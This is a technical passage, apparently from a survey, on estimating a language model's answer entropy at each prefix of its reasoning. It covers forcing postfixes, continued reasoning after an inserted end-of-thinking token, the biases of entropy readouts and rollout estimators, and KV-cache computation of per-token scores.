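It helps if the postfix begins a reply in the format the prompt requested. Boppana and colleagues' prompt requested JSON with the key "answer", so their postfix was the natural start of the reply. They chose it because it produced the highest rate of immediate letter answers. For tool calls, where a model has to call a software function instead of answering in prose, Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for a bracketed list of calls, so the bracket was also a natural start. But the next token reflects only the choice of function. If the model assigns nearly all its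 probability to one function, the first-token entropy is close to 0, even if the model is uncertain which date to pass to that function. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses a different answer prefix for each task.

Measuring $H_0$, the answer entropy with no reasoning, also requires a postfix. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts an empty reasoning block before an answer tag. On 67% of test questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning freely. Reasoning is supposed to change some answers, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the postfix failed. With the same answer tag, adding the reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate for two-thirds of the questions.

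### When an added phrase helps

Wang and colleagues compared the end-of-thinking token alone with the same token followed by "The final answer:". They plotted first-token entropy along the reasoning for MATH-500 questions and checked whether it settled when accuracy did. For two distilled models (trained on a larger model's outputs) from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, entropy settled when accuracy did only if the phrase was included. For two models from later that year, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, it did so with or without the phrase.

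The two older models were reading reasoning that other models had written, but this probably doesn't explain why their entropies were less informative. The pattern was the same on reasoning by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which the newer models hadn't written either. However, the evidence is limited to plotted curves for a few questions.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues used the entropy to decide when to stop reasoning and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against tokens used. The phrase increased this area slightly for all three models they tried, including the two newer ones. A model can process all the tokens of a fixed phrase in parallel, so including it adds almost no overhead and there is little reason to leave it out.

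A postfix that passes these tests could still be too noisy for scoring tokens. A stopping rule needs entropy to fall and then level off over thousands of tokens, and it can average out fluctuations. A token's score is the difference between two neighbouring entropy values, and that difference may well be smaller than the fluctuations.

### Reasoning that continues after the end-of-thinking token

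Inserting the end-of-thinking token by hand after unfinished reasoning reproduces the usual layout, but the model may not switch to answering. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the model fails to switch.

Koh and colleagues ran four reasoning models on five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). They cut the reasoning short with two early-exit methods. DEER probes the model at each "Wait" and stops the reasoning if confidence is above 0.95, while Dynasor probes every 256 tokens and stops it after three consistent answers in a row. They then inserted the end-of-thinking token, let the model write its reply, and counted the replies in which the model wrote a second end-of-thinking token, a sign that it had still been reasoning.

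The table gives the percentage of such replies, averaged over the five benchmarks. The last two columns cover only the questions on which DEER or Dynasor stopped the reasoning early.

| Model | DEER, all questions | Dynasor, all questions | DEER, early exits | Dynasor, early exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 | 22.1 | 43.3 |
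| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 24.7 |

When a model ended its reasoning on its own, it never wrote a second token. Those cases lower the rates for all questions, so the early-exit columns are the better guide for anyone who uses a postfix. The rates for the two 14-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of ten or more, so size can't be the only cause. Koh and colleagues suggest that training method may matter.

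The rate also depended on how much reasoning was missing. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, it was low when the cut removed less than 20% of the reasoning, and about 40% when it removed 90–100%. The first tenth of the token scores in any chain comes from prefixes cut this early. With an empty reasoning block, QwQ-32B wrote a second token 60.3% of the time, but R1-Distill-14B never did. An early cut therefore seems to disrupt R1-Distill-14B more than an empty block does.

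The text before the second end-of-thinking token looks like ordinary reasoning. On AIME with DEER, R1-Distill-14B wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before that token, with 22 instances of "Wait", and 463 tokens after it, with no instances. Across 168 such replies, the length of the first part correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens the early exit had saved. The model seems to have been doing the reasoning that the early exit had skipped.

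Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave too little weight to the inserted end-of-thinking token. These models are transformers, which compute a score for each earlier token and use the scores to set how much each one influences the next token. Koh and colleagues added a constant to the inserted token's score in every layer while the model wrote its reply. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the rate of second end-of-thinking tokens fell from 16.3% to 3.8% and average reply length fell from 1,252 tokens to 667, while accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Boosting other positions didn't have this effect, and boosting the token just before the inserted one, usually a formatting token, made the problem worse. For QwQ-32B, the rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. Koh and colleagues think that model may have learned to write the token twice.

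The extra reasoning was often useful. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where R1-Distill-14B had written a second token after a DEER exit, strengthening attention to the first one lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Early exiting involves a trade-off between accuracy and length, but when the goal is to measure answer entropy, the extra reasoning biases the result. If the model can keep working after the postfix, its answer reflects what it could work out from the prefix with more time, so the entropy will be too low at the prefixes where the reasoning is incomplete.

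Changing the inserted text worked about as well as changing the attention. When the plain end-of-thinking token was inserted after R1-Distill-14B's reasoning, the model wrote a second one in 16.3% of replies. On the same reasoning, inserting the token twice reduced that rate to 4.4%, and opening a boxed answer after the token reduced it to 1.6%. Adding a sentence before the token to announce the final answer worked best, reducing the rate to 0.1%. Blocking the model from writing a second token brought the rate to 0, but replies grew to 2,189 tokens on average and accuracy fell to 69.4%. So a reply without a second end-of-thinking token may still contain a lot of reasoning. R1-Distill-1.5B, which looks almost faultless in the table, wrote "Wait" in 51 of its 2,087 replies after Dynasor. Only 2 of the 51 contained a second token, and 31 reached the length limit.

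*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) also reports this behaviour, which it calls reasoning leakage. Interrupting models early on hard mathematics and coding tasks sometimes made their final answers up to ten times longer. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model that kept reasoning after its token budget ran out and then closed its reasoning a second time. Adding examples of truncated reasoning to its training data fixed this. Similar training might be why Wang and colleagues' newer models didn't need the added phrase, though that is a guess.

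These experiments looked at whole replies, not at the first token after the postfix. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the first token after a bare end-of-thinking token often doesn't begin an answer, most of all at early prefixes. This would distort first-token entropy in a predictable way. If $m$ is the probability that the next token begins an answer, the entropy splits as

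$$H = H_b(m) + m\,H^{\text{answer}} + (1-m)\,H^{\text{other}},$$

where $H_b(m)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer comes next, and the other two entropies are those among answer openings and among everything else. Suppose that at an early prefix the model resumes reasoning with "Wait" half the time and otherwise answers, splitting 90/10 between two answers that start with different tokens. The entropy is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.469 = 1.234$ bits. Later in the chain the model always answers at once, still splitting 90/10, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. The token scores in between add up to 0.766 bits, although the model is no surer of its answer than before.

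### Cutting in the middle of a sentence

Step-by-step methods cut the reasoning at the end of a line or paragraph, where it could plausibly stop. He et al. cut after every token, so nearly all of their cuts fall inside a sentence and some fall inside a number. This adds a source of error, because the position of a cut can itself change the entropy.

One reason is that the text becomes unlike anything the model would write. A reasoning model usually ends its reasoning after a finished sentence and a line break, and hardly ever after "So 17 × 20 is". Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. Forced answers did worse than these probes in their small distilled models, and they suspect abrupt endings are the reason. They made their cuts between paragraphs, so cuts inside a sentence could well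 be worse. Line breaks also make a difference. When Koh and colleagues put the second copy of the end-of-thinking token directly after the first, without the usual line breaks between them, the rate of further end-of-thinking tokens rose from 4.4% to 6.4%, and replies were about 30% longer.

Forcing an answer partway through a number is a particular problem in models that write numbers one digit at a time. Suppose a model is working out the earlier sum, 17 + 28, and its forced answers split 90/10 between 45 and 35 just before it writes "45". After the "4", the reasoning reads as if the sum were 4, and the forced answers might split 70/30 between 45 and 4. After the "5", they might be 99% 45.

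| Reasoning ends with | Forced answers | $H_t$ (bits) | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the sum is" | 90% 45, 10% 35 | 0.469 | |
| "the sum is 4" | 70% 45, 30% 4 | 0.881 | −0.412 |
| "the sum is 45" | 99% 45, 1% 35 | 0.081 | 0.800 |

Splitting the number makes the "4" seem to hurt and the "5" seem decisive. Their scores add up to 0.388 bits, the drop in uncertainty across the whole number.

When the reasoning is cut off partway, the forced answer can be whatever value the model was discussing at that point. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to copy the answer stated in it rather than retrace the steps. If a prefix ends with "17 × 20 = 340", some forced answers may be 340 simply because it is the last number in the text. In Boppana and colleagues' 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, forced answers became worse at predicting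 the final answer in the second half of the reasoning, even though the models had more reasoning to use. The researchers suggest that the models may have been relying too heavily on the calculation in progress.

A forced answer might even be a value the model hasn't written yet. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines positions just before a model mentions a candidate that will not be its final answer. At those positions, trained probes recovered the upcoming candidate much more accurately than the final answer. The probes read internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that forced answers behave the same way. But if a model has just written "forgetting to carry would give", a forced answer could plausibly be 35.

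Wang and colleagues measured entropy at paragraph breaks and also every 50, 100 or 200 tokens, regardless of where sentences ended. Both sets of curves had the same overall shape and tracked accuracy. Cutting mid-sentence therefore doesn't seem to ruin the long-run trend, at least for the one newer model in this comparison. We can infer little from this about the difference between neighbouring tokens, where an error of half a bit could easily exceed the real change.

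The best remedy is to add up the token scores within each sentence. The sum is the answer entropy before the sentence minus the answer entropy after it, so errors from cuts inside the sentence cancel. Anyone who only wants to know which sentences mattered can cut just at sentence ends, which also avoids most of the computation. Giving each token its own score, as He and colleagues do, requires either accepting cuts inside sentences or dividing each sentence's score among its tokens, which loses the distinction between them. Koh and colleagues' announcing sentence might make an interruption less abrupt, but it would itself look out of place after half a clause, and they didn't test it there.

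### Checking a postfix

The most direct check is to record $m$, the total probability on tokens that could begin a valid answer, at every prefix. This is easy for multiple choice. Boppana and colleagues read the probabilities of the four letters from the 20 most likely next tokens and rescaled them to sum to 1. The rescaled numbers should be reported with $m$, because they can look the same whether the letters share 2% or 98% of the probability. If $m$ is high throughout, the postfix is forcing an answer as intended. If $m$ rises during the reasoning, part of the fall in first-token entropy probably reflects the format, and $H^{\text{answer}}$ is the safer quantity to compare, provided $m$ isn't tiny.

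Open-ended answers make $m$ harder to define. A digit, a minus sign or a dollar sign could begin a number, and "The" might begin either a statement of the answer or more reasoning. Opening a boxed answer in the postfix removes much of this ambiguity, but it may also force a guess from a model that was about to resume reasoning.

Repeating the measurement with several postfixes shows whether the result depends on the wording. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) compared three phrases, using Qwen3-8B on the Game of 24 number puzzle. One announces the final answer, another refers back to the reasoning so far, and the third introduces the model's current best answer. Across 100 unfinished chains, the model's internal representations of the answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The accuracy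 of the full search method stayed between 94.4% and 94.6%. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure entropy, the three phrases are near-synonyms, and 0.95 is hard to interpret without the similarity between unrelated answers for comparison.

A stricter version would check whether postfixes of different kinds, such as an answer tag and a boxed answer, agree on which tokens have large scores and on the sign of those scores. A token that scores 0.5 bits with one postfix and −0.2 bits with the other shouldn't receive credit based on either score. If one postfix always gives an uncertainty estimate 0.3 bits higher than the other, subtracting one estimate from the next to get a token's score cancels the offset.

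It also helps to read what the model writes after the postfix, at early and late prefixes and at a few cuts inside numbers. "Wait", a second end-of-thinking token or a fresh calculation means that the model is still working. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) samples five answers every 30 tokens and keeps them short to leave the model less room to solve the problem again. The limit has to suit the task. Koh and colleagues' probes allowed 2 tokens for a multiple-choice letter and 30 for MATH-500, where an answer can be a long formula. Samples that reach the limit without an answer should count as failures, because dropping them would keep only the replies in which the model was ready to answer and make it look more certain at early prefixes than it is.

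One can use the same samples to check whether forced answers are just intermediate values from the calculation, by comparing each one with the next number in the chain and with the model's final answer. If the next number is the better match, the scores around it probably reflect the text of the calculation more than any change in what the model would answer.

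## Reading an answer distribution from the model

After a postfix has made the model answer, an experimenter still has to compute an entropy from its output. A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, but most answers are several tokens long. He and colleagues use only the first token of the answer. This loses nothing when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, but when it is a number, the method can miss the entire change that a reasoning token caused.

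### Four readouts

Write $C$ for the prefix with its postfix, and $p(v \mid C)$ for the probability that the next token is $v$. The first-token entropy is

$$H_1(C) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid C)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(v \mid C)},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. He and colleagues take their "probability distribution over answers" from the model's output at the last position of the postfix, which amounts to this quantity. Wang and colleagues use it too. It costs about as much as writing one more token.

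Guo feeds the known correct answer to the model, a technique called teacher forcing, then computes the next-token entropy at each position and averages the results. This also takes little compute, because the model can process the whole answer in parallel, but it requires an answer key.

A third option is to have the model generate one answer greedily and use its probability. Wang and colleagues compared this with their own method, using the confidence score from DEER, an early-exit method. They computed the score as the geometric mean of the probabilities of five greedily chosen tokens.

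The fourth option is to sample $K$ complete answers, called rollouts, group the ones that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. Wang and colleagues found that even one rollout took more than 50 times as long as computing the first-token entropy.

| Readout | Estimate in bits | Work at each prefix | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | $H_1(C)$ | one pass over the postfix | ignores later tokens |
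| Entropy along the correct answer | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_1(C, y_{<i})$ | one pass over the postfix and answer | follows only one answer |
| Greedy answer | $\sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p(a_i \mid C, a_{<i})}$ | one short answer | usually too low |
| Grouped rollouts | $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{K}\log_2\frac{K}{n_g}$ | $K$ full answers | too low for small $K$, and noisy |

In the table, $y_{<i}$ and $a_{<i}$ are the answer tokens before position $i$, and $n_g$ is the number of rollouts in group $g$. The greedy row uses the answer's log probability, without averaging over its length, so that its units match the other rows.

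### What the first token leaves out

Suppose an answer consists of tokens $T_1, \dots, T_N$, with an end marker filling up the shorter answers. The model's probability for the whole string is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(T_1,\dots,T_N \mid C)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{p(T_i \mid C, T_{<i})}.$$

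Averaging both sides over the answers the model might write gives the decomposition that Wang and colleagues use:

$$H_N(C) = H_1(C) + \mathbb{E}\big[H_1(C,T_1)\big] + \dots + \mathbb{E}\big[H_1(C,T_1,\dots,T_{N-1})\big].$$

None of these terms can be negative, so the first-token entropy is a lower bound on the entropy of the answer string. High first-token entropy therefore means the string is uncertain, but later tokens may still be uncertain when it is low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition doesn't show whether low entropy in the first token leads to low entropy in the answer.

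The bound is no help with token scores, which are differences. Write $R$ for the sum of all the terms after the first. Then

$$\text{drop in } H_N = \text{drop in } H_1 + (R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}),$$

and the bracket can be positive or negative. Subtracting one lower bound from another bounds nothing.

For example, suppose a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits numbers into digits, and the forced answers are 18, 12 and 9, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The answer entropy is 1.361 bits. The first token is "1" with probability 0.9 and "9" with probability 0.1, so its entropy is 0.469 bits. The other 0.892 bits come from the second digit, because after a "1" the probability is split almost evenly between "8" and "2".

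The next reasoning token nearly rules out 12, and the probabilities become 0.88, 0.02 and 0.1. The answer entropy falls to 0.607 bits, so the token should score 0.754. But the first digit is still "1" with probability 0.9, so the first-token entropy stays at 0.469 bits and the token scores 0.

The score can also have the wrong sign. If the forced answers are split evenly between 18 and 12 before a reasoning token, and are 90% 18 and 10% 9 after it, the answer entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. But the first-token entropy rises from 0 to 0.469 bits, so the reasoning token gets a negative score even though it made the model surer of its answer.

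The Qwen2.5 models that He and colleagues trained do split numbers into single digits, and most of their training questions were mathematics problems. On those questions, their score probably rewards tokens that settle the leading digit, or whatever else the answer opens with. That may still be a useful training signal, since settling the leading digit often goes along with settling the number. The error is also more limited over a whole chain than for a single token, whose score can be too large or have the wrong sign. If the model ends up certain of its answer, both entropies end at 0, and the first-token scores add up to a total that is too small but never negative.

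### Using one answer to stand for all

Guo's average does reflect the change in the example, provided that 18 is the correct answer. Teacher forcing gives the model the "1", and its uncertainty about the second digit then falls from 0.991 bits to 0.154. The first digit's entropy doesn't change, so the average of the two falls from 0.730 bits to 0.311.

If the correct answer is 9, the same model with the same probabilities gets a score of 0, because the path never goes through the "1". Guo distinguishes his formula from cross-entropy because it adds up entropies over the whole vocabulary instead of using the probability of the correct token. But the correct answer still determines where he measures those entropies. If a model is certain of a wrong answer, it has almost no entropy at the first token. Teacher forcing then gives it a first digit it would never have written, so its uncertainty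 about the second digit is measured in a situation that wouldn't arise when it answers freely. The readout is reasonable for studying problems with known answers, but it can't be used when the answer is unknown, which is the case in most practical uses.

The greedy answer can be scored without an answer key. Wang and colleagues describe its confidence score, when converted back to a logarithm and not averaged over length, as a one-sample estimate of the answer entropy. This would be right for an answer drawn at random from the model's distribution, since entropy is the average of $\log_2(1/p)$ over such draws. But a greedy answer is usually the most probable one, so its $\log_2(1/p)$ is usually lower than the entropy. In the example, it is 1 bit before the token, while the entropy is 1.361 bits.

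Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer. If 9 has probability 0.4 and 12 and 18 each have probability 0.3, the model starts with "1", which has probability 0.6, and ends up with 12 or 18, even though 9 is more likely than either.

| Readout, in bits | Before the token | After it | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy of the answer | 1.361 | 0.607 | 0.754 |
| First-token entropy | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.000 |
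| Average entropy along "18" | 0.730 | 0.311 | 0.419 |
| Greedy answer | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Eight rollouts, on average | 1.158 | 0.446 | 0.712 |

First-token entropy is the only one of these measures that misses the change completely. Yet it did about as well as greedy confidence when Wang and colleagues used each to decide when to stop reasoning on MATH-500. As with the choice of postfix, a measure can work well for deciding when to stop and still give poor token scores.

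### Different strings for the same answer

A model can write the same answer as several different strings, which so far have counted as separate answers. For example, a model that is certain the answer is 18 dollars might write "18" 50% of the time, "$18" 30% of the time and "eighteen" 20% of the time. The entropy of the strings is then 1.485 bits, although the entropy of the answer is 0. The first-token entropy is also 1.485 bits here, because the three strings start with different tokens.

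Since each string has one meaning, the chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(\text{string}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{string} \mid \text{meaning}).$$

The last term is uncertainty about wording. Because of it, first-token entropy can be above or below the entropy of the answer, even though it is a lower bound on the entropy of the string. Wording uncertainty also distorts token scores. If "$" has just appeared before an amount in the reasoning, the model may start putting "$" in front of every forced answer. The entropy of the strings then falls by 1.485 bits, and the dollar sign gets a score that makes it look like a major reasoning step.

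Grouping answers by meaning before computing the entropy fixes this problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced this method, called semantic entropy. The method samples several answers, puts two in the same group if each implies the other, adds up the probabilities within each group, and takes the entropy over groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers. When a model's probabilities aren't available, the share of rollouts in each group can replace them.

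Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is easiest in mathematics. Wang and colleagues marked answers as correct using SymPy, a computer algebra program that can recognize when two formulas are equal, and the same check could group equivalent answers. For open-ended science questions, they had a language model judge whether an answer was correct. Such a judge makes mistakes, and if it groups two answers together at one prefix and separates them at the next, the entropy jumps even though the distribution of answers hasn't changed.

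### How many rollouts are enough

Rollouts avoid both problems above, but a small sample tends to make the model look too certain. With eight rollouts, the answer 9 in the example, which has probability 0.1, fails to appear 43% of the time. The entropy calculated from eight rollouts averages 1.158 bits instead of 1.361, and it can never exceed 3 bits, however many answers the model is considering. For larger samples, the shortfall is roughly

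$$\frac{m-1}{2K\ln 2} \text{ bits},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible answers. With three answers that comes to 0.045 bits at 32 rollouts.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a simpler measure, the number of distinct answers in $K$ rollouts. They stopped the reasoning when this number fell to a threshold of 1, 2 or 3, and tried 8, 16 and 32 rollouts. With 8, the rule stopped the reasoning too early and did worse than the other methods. It worked well only with 16 or more, but those rollouts used far more tokens than the rule saved.

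Eight rollouts are too few. If the model is split 90/10 between two answers, all eight agree 43% of the time. Wang and colleagues checked after every paragraph, so the rule could stop by accident at each one. If the split stays at 90/10 for five paragraphs, the chance of at least one false stop with a threshold of 1 is 94%.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that semantic entropy calculated from shares of rollouts is too low at typical sample sizes, and tested corrections for it. One comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If $f_1$ answers appear exactly once among $K$ rollouts, the estimated coverage is $\hat c = 1 - f_1/K$. The Chao–Shen estimator is then

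$$\hat H = \sum_g \frac{\hat c\,\hat p_g \log_2 \frac{1}{\hat c\,\hat p_g}}{1 - (1 - \hat c\,\hat p_g)^K},$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the share of rollouts in group $g$. It lowers every share to make room for answers that haven't appeared, and gives extra weight to rare answers because others like them were probably missed.

McCabe and colleagues improved the coverage estimate by also accounting for how similar the answers are in meaning. With ten rollouts, their version was more accurate than the uncorrected entropy for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error for Gemma-3-12B from 1.79 to 0.69. These errors are approximate because the reference value was estimated from 100 answers.

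I would hesitate to apply such a correction to token scores. Suppose eight rollouts split 5/2/1 before a token and 5/3/0 after it, a difference of one rollout. The uncorrected entropy falls by 0.344 bits and the Chao–Shen estimate by 0.645 bits, so the correction nearly doubles the effect of one random draw.

For differences, bias is often a smaller problem than noise. Most of the bias cancels in the example, where the average score from eight rollouts is 0.712 against a true 0.754. The noise doesn't cancel, and if the answer distribution stays close to 0.5/0.4/0.1 from one token to the next, a score from 32 rollouts per prefix has a standard error of about 0.17 bits. Reducing that to 0.01 bits would take about 9,000 rollouts at every prefix. Rollouts can show that a paragraph mattered, but they are too noisy to score most individual tokens.

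Decoding settings change the answer distribution, so two readouts can disagree simply because they describe differently adjusted distributions. Wang and colleagues sampled their rollouts at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and with a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens, but they computed first-token entropy from the full, unadjusted probabilities. If 18, 12 and 9 were single tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, those settings would eliminate 9 and reduce the entropy from 1.361 bits to 0.975.

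### Whether first tokens match written answers

Even when each answer starts with a different token, the model's probabilities for those tokens may not match the answers it then writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a large mismatch between the first token and the written answers of instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, especially where a model is likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU than answers read from the first token.

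Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways that reading an answer from the first token can fail. The most likely first token may not be an option letter, or it may be a letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". They started the model's reply with a phrase that introduces its answer, and measured how often the most likely next token was an option letter. On MMLU, the rate rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.9% to 97.0% for Qwen-2-7B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4. They accepted a letter only if nothing except spaces or line breaks came before it, so some of Phi-4's failures may be due to formatting.

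With the phrase added, first-token accuracy often matched the accuracy of freely written answers. The models' confidence also came closer to their accuracy, which matters more for entropy. But two methods can have the same accuracy and still disagree on individual questions. A token score needs a 60/40 split between letters to correspond to a 60/40 split among written answers, which is easy to check with rollouts at a few prefixes.

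Newer models may need this check more. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their responses with each of their 20 most likely first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet its accuracy was almost the same with the others. In a base model, which had a more even distribution, accuracy fell from 70.01% with the most likely first token to 55.30% with the twentieth. The experiment varied the start of whole responses, not of forced answers, so the result matters mainly for postfixes that don't fix how the answer begins, such as a bare end-of-thinking token.

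A space at the end of the postfix can also distort the readout. In many tokenizers, a word and the space before it form one token, so a postfix that ends in a space stops in the middle of a token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) tested prompts that end partway through a token in Chinese, in languages with long compound words, and in code. Models assigned the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they assigned it when the prompt ended at a token boundary, and larger models were often worse. Wang and colleagues' added phrase, "The final answer:", ends in a space. That space is probably harmless before digits, which many tokenizers keep separate from the space, but riskier before a word or an option letter.

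### Which readout for which answer

For multiple-choice questions, the first answer token is enough to read the distribution, because the possible answers are known and each has its own letter. The entropy over the letters is exact if nearly all the probability is on them. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that He and colleagues tested, suits their readout much better than their mathematics problems do.

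For short numbers, it is better to search through the possible answers. *Think or Not?* does this on mathematics problems. It starts from a postfix that opens a boxed answer and follows the possible next tokens until the box closes, up to a limit of ten tokens. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path and keeps the five most probable answers. In the 18/12/9 example, this would find all three answers and give the exact entropy. Because the search isn't random, the difference in entropy between two neighbouring prefixes has no sampling noise.

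One still has to group equivalent strings and report the total probability of the answers found, because five answers that share 60% of the probability leave 40% unaccounted for. One could also use a single list of candidates for the whole chain and compute the probability of each at every prefix, so that scores don't change just because an answer entered or left the top five. The first token distinguishes answers more reliably if the tokenizer keeps up to three digits together, since 18 and 12 are then different tokens, but 18,250 and 18,900 may still start with the same one.

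Proof problems have no short list of possible answers, and two correct proofs may have little in common. *Think or Not?* leaves questions without a single correct answer to future work. One can measure the entropy of a model's verdict on whether a theorem is true, but the model may put nearly all its probability on "true" and still be unable to prove the theorem.

When the answer is code, the first token is often a formatting mark or a routine keyword, and Wang and colleagues warn that it is a poor indicator of whether a long program will work. Comparing programs as strings is no better, because programs that differ on every line can do the same thing. A sensible way to group programs is to run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. That requires many complete programs for each prefix, so it is practical only at a few points in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest asking a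 small model whether the reasoning so far is sufficient and using the probability it assigns to "yes". This would take much less compute, but it rates the reasoning instead of measuring uncertainty about the answer, so two prefixes with the same answer entropy could get quite different ratings.

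## Computing a score for every token

Scoring a chain of 2,000 reasoning tokens requires 2,001 values of the answer's entropy, one before the first token and one after each token. The entropy after one token is also the entropy before the next, so one run of the model per prefix is enough, although He and colleagues describe two runs per token. The main difficulty is to avoid reprocessing the same text for every prefix.

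### The algorithm

When a language model processes a token, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector that later tokens use to attend to it. The KV cache stores these vectors so that the model can continue a text without reprocessing it. In the pseudocode below, `Q` is the question, `x[1]` to `x[T]` are the reasoning tokens, `F` is a postfix of `K` tokens, and `B` is the number of postfixes in a batch.

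```
run the model once on Q, x[1], ..., x[T] and keep the KV cache

for each batch of B values of t from 0 to T:
    for every t in the batch, in parallel:
        run F at positions |Q|+t+1, ..., |Q|+t+K,
            attending only to Q, x[1..t] and earlier tokens of F
        p    = next-token probabilities after the last token of F
        H[t] = sum over tokens v of p[v] * log2(1 / p[v])

for t = 1 to T:
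    score[t] = H[t-1] - H[t]
```

The line for `H[t]` computes first-token entropy, and any of the other readouts from the previous section could replace it at a higher cost.

A single pass over the finished reasoning is enough because each token attends only to earlier ones. As *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues, the keys and values for the first $t$ tokens therefore don't depend on the text that follows. So the cache for the whole chain contains a correct cache for every prefix.

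However, it also contains the rest of the reasoning, which the postfix at position $t$ must not attend to. Otherwise, the model has access to its later conclusions from the start, and most scores come out close to 0. This error is easy to miss because those scores would be plausible for a model that could predict the answer before reasoning. The postfix's position numbers also have to continue from $t$ instead of from the end of the chain.

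Recomputing a dozen prefixes from scratch and comparing their entropies with the cached ones catches both mistakes. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026), which runs two continuations from one cached query in a search model, uses a similar test. It requires the cached results to match a full recomputation up to rounding error.

Rounding error can be larger than a token's score. Many programs run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, are often in that range. If rounding raises the likelier answer's logit by one step, a 90/10 split becomes roughly 91/9 and the entropy falls from 0.469 bits to 0.434. Computing the last layer in 32-bit precision avoids this particular error and takes little extra computation.

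The same probe works while a model is still writing, but the program must then remove the postfix and any forced answer from the cache before the reasoning continues. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) does this, probing every 64 tokens.

### What it costs

The simplest measure of compute is the number of token positions the model processes. The table gives this number for 2,000 reasoning tokens and a four-token postfix, not counting the question's tokens.

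| Method | Reasoning positions | Postfix positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute every prefix | 2,001,000 | 8,004 | 2,009,004 |
| Cache, probe after every token | 2,000 | 8,004 | 10,004 |
| Cache, probe every 100 tokens | 2,000 | 84 | 2,084 |

Caching reduces the total by a factor of about 200. Even so, probing after every token processes four times as many positions as the original pass, while probing every 100 tokens adds only about 80 positions.

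He and colleagues call the caching step "KV-cache preloading" and estimate its cost by counting the work done in attention. For a chain of length $L$ and a model of width $d$, recomputing every prefix costs $O(L^3 d)$, which is correct. With caching, they give $O((K^3 + L^2)d)$, where $K$ is the length of the postfix. That leaves out most of the remaining work. Each of the $K$ postfix tokens attends to the whole prefix, so the probes together cost about

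$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} K\,l\,d \approx \tfrac{1}{2} K L^2 d.$$

The total is therefore $O(KL^2 d)$. For a postfix of fixed length, this grows with the square of $L$, so the paper's main claim, that caching reduces the computation from cubic to quadratic, is correct. But the constant factor matters in practice. In the 2,000-token example, the original pass compares about 2 million pairs of tokens, and the probes compare another 8 million. Without a cache, the number of comparisons is 1.34 billion.

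They also write that the compute needed for each entropy depends only on the length of the postfix. This is true of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but attention takes more compute as the prefix grows. A diagram in the same paper correctly gives the compute for one probe as $O(KLd)$. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the compute as linear in the length of the reasoning. In their measurements, a probe took less than 0.1 seconds even after 8,000 tokens.

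He and colleagues' other technique, chunk-wise forwarding, divides the chain into chunks and runs all the postfixes for a chunk in one batch. The postfixes share the cache for everything before the chunk, and each one also needs the chunk's own tokens up to its position. They estimate the cost as

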